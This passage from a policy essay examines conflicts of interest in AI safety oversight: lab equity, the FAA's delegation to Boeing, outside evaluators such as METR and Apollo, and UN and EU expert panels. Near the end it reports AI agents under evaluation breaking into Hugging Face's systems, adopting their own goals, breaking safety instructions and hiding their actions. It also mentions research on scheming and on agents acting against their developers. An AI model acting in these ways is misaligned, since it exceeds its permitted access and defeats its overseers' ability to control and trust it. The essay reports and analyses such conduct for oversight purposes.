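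Some employees who keep their shares say that the money hardly affects them and that they have never thought about the share price when arguing for a costly safety measure. This is weak evidence because, as the National Academies committee pointed out, people can be influenced without noticing. A better reply is that other pressures matter more. Safety staff who gave up their shares would still have a salary, a prestigious job, and friends who mostly believe in the company. These pressures may matter more, but that is a reason to deal with them as well as the shares.

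Some employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, so they gain less personally from a high share price but still want one to fund those causes. If their colleagues plan to fund the same causes with far larger holdings, an employee who gave up their own shares would barely change that motive.

Opponents of a ban also worry about recruitment. Shares make up a large part of pay at these companies, so safety staff who had to refuse them without compensation would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable. The most committed people might accept that, but researchers with only a moderate interest in safety might choose other work, and a laboratory needs many of them. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would answer much of this objection, although they would miss any later rise in the share price.

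Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would set them apart from their colleagues, even if the pay were equal. An employee who says "this will cost me as much as it costs you" may persuade other shareholders more easily than someone with nothing at stake. The opposite is probably true with the public, since outsiders can't easily tell what serves a company's interests and have good reason to prefer a reviewer who clearly gains nothing from a release.

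The arguments for cash pay seem strongest for the few people who must approve a release. A ban that covered only safety researchers would miss the executives who make the final decision and may well hold much larger stakes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is among the people a ban would most need to cover, and is also the hardest to include.

### How aircraft makers' employees came to act for the regulator

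Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States, but the engineers who understand the design best work for the manufacturer. US law therefore lets the FAA delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to qualified private individuals.

For much of that history, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and they dealt directly with the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates the work to a company instead. The company chooses and manages a unit of its own employees, and the FAA supervises the unit as a whole. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the company's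 unit.

Boeing's in-house reviewers represent the FAA when they check whether a part meets the rules, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. They are in a similar position to an engineer at an AI laboratory who reviews the company's own model, except that a public agency sets the standard Boeing's reviewers must apply.

The main argument for delegation is cost. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary to study certification also supported delegation and recommended improving it.

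### What investigators found in the 737 MAX case

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, listed conflicted representation among its main findings. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and didn't tell the agency. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it to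 the FAA.

A year later, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this. The FAA had delegated the work to such employees because of their expertise. This one understood why the description mattered and used that knowledge to help Boeing.

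Boeing's own survey suggests that pressure was common. In 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding, and those who feared consequences may have answered less candidly. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a much smaller group of Boeing's unit members, and about a third described similar problems.

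In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members' independence. But the employees were only part of the failure. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. Boeing had kept important information from the FAA, including how much more powerful MCAS had become during development, so an independent reviewer who relied on the same documents might have missed the danger too.

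### The 2020 law and delegation since then

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. For makers of large passenger aircraft, the FAA must now approve each person the company selects for its unit. The FAA also assigns advisers that unit members can contact directly. A supervisor who interferes with a member's work for the FAA can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The law also limits what the FAA may delegate when a critical design feature depends on untested assumptions about how pilots will react.

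These changes deal with appointment, communication and retaliation, but the members still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. This also matters to the dispute over shares, because a reviewer on a cash salary still depends on a manager's goodwill.

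After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of that work, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years in June 2025, though the agency can withdraw it sooner.

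### Where the comparison with laboratories holds

AI laboratories and Boeing rely on their own employees to review safety for the same reason, and those employees face similar pressure. A safety finding can delay a product the whole company is waiting for, and the reviewer's manager may be responsible for the schedule. The 737 MAX also shows that expertise is of little use if the experts keep quiet. Anthropic's promise to show its risk reports to hundreds of employees might help, because a problem is harder to hide when many people know about it.

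The reviewers differ mainly in who gives them their authority. Boeing's unit members act for the FAA, which can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. OpenAI's advisory group gets its authority from the chief executive, and Anthropic's officer gets it from a policy the company calls voluntary and its board can change. A laboratory's board mostly answers to the company and its owners unless the law says otherwise.

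The law has some role in OpenAI's internal safety review. Delaware's attorney general backs the company's safety committee, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the public safety framework that California requires and a summary of the one it keeps under the European Union's code of practice. The same document makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risk for European purposes. But OpenAI still chooses its own reviewers, and its frameworks contain nothing like the FAA's approval of each member of Boeing's unit or the penalty for supervisors who interfere.

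Laboratories also write most of the standards they apply. A Boeing engineer checks a part against federal rules, and a second engineer can check whether the first applied them correctly. OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard leaves far more room for a reviewer with a stake in the result to reach a convenient conclusion in good faith.

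Reviewers at AI laboratories also have less time. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, from Boeing's application in 2012 to approval in 2017, and still missed a mistake. The leading laboratories release several models a year, so a board committee that can only reverse a decision may have days to find a mistake.

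## Outside evaluators of AI laboratories

The members of Boeing's certification unit and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are paid by the company whose product they judge. Outside evaluators don't work for the laboratory they evaluate, so they have no institutional conflict. But they depend on it for access to its models, records and staff, and it may also offer them fees, free use of its models or a future job.

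METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research assesses the risk of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers. Transluce, another nonprofit, evaluates how models behave, including in conversations about mental health. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work.

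### How evaluators moved inside the companies

METR (2025) reported evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to commit dangerous sabotage. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument, so METR could see what the company planned to leave out.

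On December 4, 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. METR used the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against those companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

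The companies promised outside evaluators much closer access in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting a team of them with ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

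Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, a company could keep this pledge while still choosing its own auditor and setting the terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter that proposed stricter terms. More than 100 people initially signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who control what they publish and can speak directly to a company's board. It also says companies should bring in several organizations, give them the same access as senior staff doing similar work, and not retaliate over unflattering findings. Some of the signatories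 run or work for evaluators, which would gain work and influence if every laboratory had to let them in. The letter asks evaluators to disclose this sort of interest, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

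Evaluators welcomed the pledges with some caution. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

### AEF-1's conflict rules

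NIH and AI conference rules mainly cover ties to the people who applied for a grant or wrote a paper. AEF-1 instead covers ties to the "system provider", the company whose system is under evaluation, so it directly addresses the subject conflict that those rules tend to miss.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the research on industry ties in social media studies, makes the most detailed criticism of the standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the standard's main conflict clauses and argues that they leave large gaps.

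Under section 2.2, the system provider must not have exercised organizational or financial control over the evaluator. A laboratory couldn't have its own subsidiary test its models and call the result independent. The clause doesn't mention control by a rival laboratory.

Section 2.4(3) requires evaluators to disclose equity ties, including any stake that a competitor of the system provider holds in the evaluator. Other rules are stricter. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation.

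The Forum's open letter, which cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms it wants, would forbid any payment or reward that depends on the findings, and any "other significant commercial business" between an evaluator and the laboratories. The word "other" presumably allows an ordinary fee for the evaluation itself. A consulting company as large as Accenture may find the ban on other business harder to meet than a small nonprofit would.

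Section 2.4(5) includes a question on whether anyone on the evaluation team is "simultaneously" employed by the company being evaluated or by one of its direct rivals. If Laboratory A is being evaluated, an engineer on loan from A or from its rival, Laboratory B, would have to answer yes, but someone who left A last week could answer no.

Section 2.4 also requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This general requirement is much broader than the specific questions. A former employee of A who still holds shares would have to report the shares under the equity clause and, arguably, the old job under the general requirement.

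Like the NIH rules, AEF-1 has a few fixed tests backed by a broad duty. At NIH, however, an official who doesn't work for the applicant decides whether an unlisted tie is a conflict, while evaluators who follow AEF-1 decide this themselves when they fill in the checklist.

### Refusing fees and charging them

Unlike Apollo, METR takes no money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which laboratories measure and sell use of their models.

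Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market rate for its work, on the grounds that a healthy evaluation industry has to pay evaluators fairly. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organizations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate.

| Tie to the developer | METR | Apollo Research | The Forum's open letter |
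|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the evaluation | Refuses | Charges the market rate | Allows, unless it depends on the findings |
| Free use of models | Accepts and discloses | Not covered in its published norms | Not covered, unless it depends on the findings |
| Other money | No company funding; no donations from laboratory employees | No grants or investments outside the contract | No other significant commercial business |
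| Staff member's financial interest | Reduces the conflict where possible and discloses what remains | Removes the person from that evaluation | Disclose and mitigate |

A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still influence an evaluator who wants to be hired again. In a hypothetical case, a developer's next contract is worth $1 million, and a harsh report would lower the evaluator's chance of winning it from 90 to 60 percent. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $300,000, even though the current contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. Refusing cash makes this problem smaller and easier to explain to the public but doesn't remove it. METR, for example, has no fee to lose, but it would lose free tokens and the access it needs for its main work if a laboratory ended the relationship.

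METR uses free tokens in two ways that should be distinguished, though its published account doesn't do so. Tokens spent on testing the donor's own model are little more than a form of access, since nobody can test a model without running it. But METR would otherwise have to pay for the tokens it uses in its general research and engineering, so those are closer to a gift.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes the central test in METR's conflict of interest policy for individual staff. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and of what the conflicted person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all of it would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

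This covers apparent conflicts as well as listed ones, so it can catch a friendship or a job offer that is not on any checklist. It also takes account of the person's role, so a conflicted employee who only proofread the report would matter less than one who chose the statistical model. The weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine an outsider's reaction, and people who share an office and a profession with laboratory employees may underestimate how odd their ties look to others. METR could reduce that risk by showing the written details to a few people with no connection to AI and asking for their reactions.

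### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's longest stay at a laboratory so far shows how these rules work in practice. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI itself. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

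According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the estimate for just over eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied the company's own figures on staffing, computing power, benchmark scores and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, most of which METR used for data analysis.

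METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of a capabilities index compiled by Epoch AI. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

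Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

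When an assessment leaves this much room for judgment, a conflict of interest could do harm even if everyone acts in good faith. An evaluator who leaned slightly toward one explanation could move the answer from "barely faster" to "nearly three times as fast" and still be able to defend every step of the reasoning.

One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct because job talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman uses the case to show that the question is too narrow. But the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures about the assessment, so METR's broader policy revealed a tie that the question did not cover.

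Disclosure was still a mild response. NIH would make a grant reviewer in the same position leave the room, but a grant panel has a dozen or more other members who can continue the discussion. This assessment had only two and a half full-time equivalents, so one evaluator could have done a large part of the work and might have been difficult to replace halfway through. METR could have avoided having to choose between disclosing the conflict and removing the evaluator if its staff had agreed in advance not to discuss jobs with a company during an assessment or for some months afterwards.

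The job talks could have biased the result in either direction. A candidate who wanted to please Anthropic might have played down a finding that made its models look risky. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that it was improving its models twice as fast. Anyone who joined the company might also receive shares. A reader can't tell from the published estimate whether the talks had any effect, and METR probably can't either.

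### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

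Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, and withholding such information may even serve safety if the worry is that everyone is moving too fast. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research, and the public can't check how well it fits each redaction.

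METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where a conclusion depends on hidden evidence. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to weigh it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, so ties such as the job talks matter more than they would if anyone could rerun the analysis.

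METR is a more credible source than Laboratory A's engineer, since it didn't build the model and doesn't depend on it for income. But the reader still can't see the tests, just as the journal editor can't see the ones behind the engineer's review comment, "our internal tests show otherwise".

Redactions mattered less in METR's pilot with four companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may arise because the November assessment covered how fast a laboratory is improving and by what means, which is what its rivals would most like to know. Redaction will probably be heaviest on that subject whoever does the evaluating, though it is one of the subjects on which outsiders most need evidence.

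The open letter would allow a "time-limited redaction process" to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's reason could probably qualify as protecting intellectual property, so the time limit would change more than the list of permitted reasons. Details of how a laboratory trained its models in mid-2026 may be worth little to a competitor two years later, and publishing them then would let others check METR's reasoning, even if too late to affect the decisions made at the time.

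Access to unredacted material also lets an evaluator compare a company's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such comparison. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

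In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The sentence in the public report was true but left out how close the estimate was to that threshold. A reviewer with only that report would have had much less reason to think a crossing plausible.

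METR (2026) had been more critical of an earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the evidence on the same topic did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and kept its original review online beside an updated one.

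The February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had not published. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate. An outside evaluator with access to both versions of the report is one of the few parties able to judge that.

These reviews count against the idea that METR simply approves what Anthropic writes. Still, in both reviews of this topic, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk while criticizing the argument for it. An honest evaluator would do that if the risk was low, but so would a slightly timid one that found it easier to fault a survey than to tell a company that its model is dangerous. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if METR had ever reviewed a model that later proved dangerous.

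### Past jobs, relatives and friends

Bak-Coleman's complaint about the word "simultaneously" applies to past work for a lab as well as to job talks. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the four-company risk report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list the researcher's former job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on the model GPT-4o, then co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of that model.

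The objection is correct about AEF-1's specific question on employment. The general disclosure clause could cover both cases, but an evaluator who had just answered "No" to that question might not think to mention an old job further down. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the four-year look-back period at *PNAS*. However, journal rules for reviewers aren't always stricter. COPE's rule on shared employers covers only current jobs, and ICMJE, whose short policy Bak-Coleman holds up as a model, sets no look-back period for reviewers.

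A look-back period would hurt evaluators more than journals, because former laboratory staff are among the few outsiders who know how a company trains and monitors its models. Evaluators could keep most of that knowledge by requiring disclosure for three years and removing people only from work on systems they helped to build. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors already include cooling-off periods, although a period set by the company under assessment mainly protects its own interests.

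The text also has a smaller gap concerning relatives. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator who transfers his shares in a company to his sister, leaves the company, and then evaluates it. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch this. AEF-1's equity rules seem to cover a spouse's direct holdings but not a sibling's. The general clause would again apply only if the evaluator were candid enough to use it. NIH's rules cover spouses, parents and children but not siblings, so they would also miss the sister's shares unless the officer treated the tie as an apparent conflict.

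In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) thinks friendships are the most serious problem. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm would have to turn down an audit if its staff had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself.

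METR relies on disclosure, and Gyges credits it for candor. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, has no specific question about friends. Anthropic's policy is stricter on personal ties, since it bars its employees' relatives, partners and housemates from reviewing its risk reports, but it does not cover former partners or close friends.

A rule against friendships would be hard to enforce in a field this small, and it would disqualify many of the people who understand the models. METR could more easily move its evaluators out of a building they share with laboratory staff, and assign each assessment to people who don't know the team under review. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with a long assessment, and somebody other than METR would apply METR's reasonable-person test.

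### Money from rivals and donors

An evaluator partly owned by a rival of the laboratory it evaluates has the same conflict of interest as an employee of Laboratory B who reviews a university's paper on Laboratory A's model. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it owns part of a company with privileged access to its main competitor, and it might gain from a report critical of OpenAI.

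AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Section 2.2 forbids only the system provider from controlling the evaluator, so as worded it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. Bak-Coleman doesn't allege that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the companies' announcements don't address the point.

The open letter closes most of this gap by opposing ownership or governance of an embedded evaluator by "frontier AI companies" in general, including rivals. It might not cover a minority investor without a board seat, though. In cardiology, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panelist with ties to a competing product's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team rarely votes, so the nearest equivalent would be to let Goodfire run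 technical tests for OpenAI and leave the conclusions about risk to another evaluator.

Donors' holdings are harder to deal with because the money reaches evaluators through intermediaries. Bak-Coleman describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring on the boards of the Forum's twelve members, and asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that monitored those companies.

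Gyges traces a link between Anthropic and METR through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the research center from which METR later split off. Gyges acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but METR recently received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but concedes that this can't be proved.

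METR's ban on donations from laboratory employees doesn't cover this money, because investors are not employees. On Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Readers can look up METR's main donors on its website, but would have to find out for themselves what those donors own.

How much a donor's stake in an AI company matters depends on what the donor wants. A philanthropist who funds METR because AI seems dangerous may prefer tough findings even if they reduce the value of an investment, and METR has many donors, including a UK government institute and large American foundations. But a charity doesn't have to ask for anything, because it can choose evaluators whose outlook already suits it, much as a company can choose which professors to fund. An evaluator could publish, beside each donation above some threshold, whether the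 donor holds a significant stake in a company under assessment or refused to say.

### Who can end the evaluation

Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough. METR tells reporters it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks only a small fraction of METR's staff evaluate models directly. That may be too pessimistic, since METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, though many do other research. The six people who moved into Anthropic's offices in October can't follow everything that happens there.

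Whether six is enough depends on the job. A small team can check a narrow claim, such as whether a risk report describes a survey correctly, and METR's reviews have found errors of that kind. Amodei's pledge was much broader, covering safety commitments, incidents and the training process. Apollo's proposal to test specific claims would suit a small team better, as long as the company doesn't choose all the claims.

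The deepest objection is that evaluators depend on the company for access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back, and Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them. AEF-1's clause on control doesn't help, because a company can influence an evaluator this way without controlling the evaluator's management or money. The general disclosure clause doesn't help much either, since every embedded evaluator would have to make the same disclosure.

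Expelling METR after a harsh report would draw unwelcome attention to Anthropic, because the company has publicly promised to host evaluators and METR can publish its findings. The company could attract less attention by answering METR's questions slowly or inviting a different evaluator next time. The open letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after unflattering findings, but its conditions are not binding unless a company or government adopts them.

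Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government and can call on legal penalties. The FAA can take back the authority it has delegated to Boeing, but METR depends on access that the laboratory it evaluates can withdraw. Gyges wanted Anthropic to at least sign a legal agreement that granted enforceable powers of oversight in addition to the right to publish.

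Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to bring in several evaluators. This gives each company less control over what the public hears, because if one evaluator softened its findings, another might contradict it. But it also lets the company compare evaluators and keep the ones it finds easiest to work with. To prevent that, someone other than the company would need the power to choose the evaluators and guarantee their access, perhaps along with a common fund to pay them.

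## Expert panels on AI risk and on laboratories' scientific results

Governments can set up expert panels whose members laboratories cannot dismiss. The members still have employers, grants and reputations, and a few work for companies whose models the panel may assess. The United Nations and the European Union treat those ties very differently.

### Who may sit on the public panels

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and it requires members to keep their disclosures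 up to date. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

Company employees may serve on the 40-member panel. A limit of two members per company stops any one company from dominating it, but twenty companies could still fill every seat. The resolution doesn't assign anyone to check members' disclosures, set a rule for recusal, or require the UN to publish the disclosures.

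Four of the 40 members of the United Nations' AI panel hold their main job at a large US technology company, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The biographies on the panel's *Panel Members* page list posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models. The page has no declarations of interest.

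Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the rules are thin because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, though they widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write its procedures and then apply them, which would mean judging their own interests and those of the colleagues who elected them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, all the member states meet to decide the conflict-of-interest policy.

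The EU's rule on employment is much stricter. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The panel's tasks include advising on which models pose a "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's call for applicants. Developers of models given that label have extra legal duties, so a biased expert could cost or save a company a lot of money.

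In the regulation that set up the panel, the European Commission (2025) wrote that experts should be independent from "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". This wording covers a subject conflict, because it applies regardless of who wrote the research or asked the question. It would exclude the engineer from Laboratory A, the employee in A's advertising division and the rival from Laboratory B. It is less clear whether it would exclude a professor whom A funds or a former employee who still holds A's shares. A university that releases its own general-purpose model could also count as a provider, which would make its professors' eligibility uncertain.

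| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | May serve, with at most two from one organization | Should be independent from any AI provider |
| What members declare | Financial, professional and personal interests | A declaration of interests |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish declarations | The AI Act makes declarations public |
| Who manages conflicts | Nobody named in the resolution | The Commission's AI Office |

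The EU panel also writes its own procedures, but under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) it can adopt only rules that its secretariat has proposed and agreed to, so the members couldn't loosen the conflict rules on their own.

The EU gives up some knowledge of how the models work by excluding company staff. The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a model's developer. The UN panel has no such power, which strengthens the case for having a few company employees on it. But those employees probably can't reveal their employers' secrets, so the UN may be getting only general expertise that it could also find at universities. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed a rule closer to the EU's, under which experts would have no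 direct ties to industry or government.

Some 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risk. Independent experts wrote its first full edition, published in January 2025, and had full discretion over its content. People at AI companies were among those who commented on drafts. The writers could check a company's factual objections before changing anything, as a journal editor can with a conflicted review. Readers could better judge the companies' influence if they could see the comments and the writers' replies.

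### The dispute over the UN panel's donors

The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the UN panel's first brief, released on September 21, 2026. The brief was about models from one company, OpenAI. That summer, AI agents under evaluation there had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

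Four days later, the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had conceded the point after the newspaper's investigation. The UN's general defense is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, which, according to its *FAQ*, "helps to ensure" that the panel's advice remains impartial. Secretary-General António Guterres had also told the new members that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would support their independence, in remarks the UN published.

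Panel members who declare a conflict of interest aren't admitting to bias. But the UN's defense is weak while the declarations stay private, because outsiders can't tell which ties members declared or what anyone did about them.

In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. The IPCC already has a committee that reviews members' confidential disclosures, while the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable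 public database.

Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received Omidyar money. The article discloses both facts in a few lines at the end. The panel could publish a similar disclosure for each of its members.

### A job at the company and a grant from its investor

The allegation in Byline Times concerns donors, not employers, and the two kinds of tie need different rules. A panel member employed by Laboratory A depends on it for a salary and perhaps for shares. Another member might run a research institute funded in part by a philanthropist who invested in A. A's interests could affect this member's judgment only if the philanthropist cared about the value of the investment, the member knew or guessed this, and the grant mattered enough to the institute.

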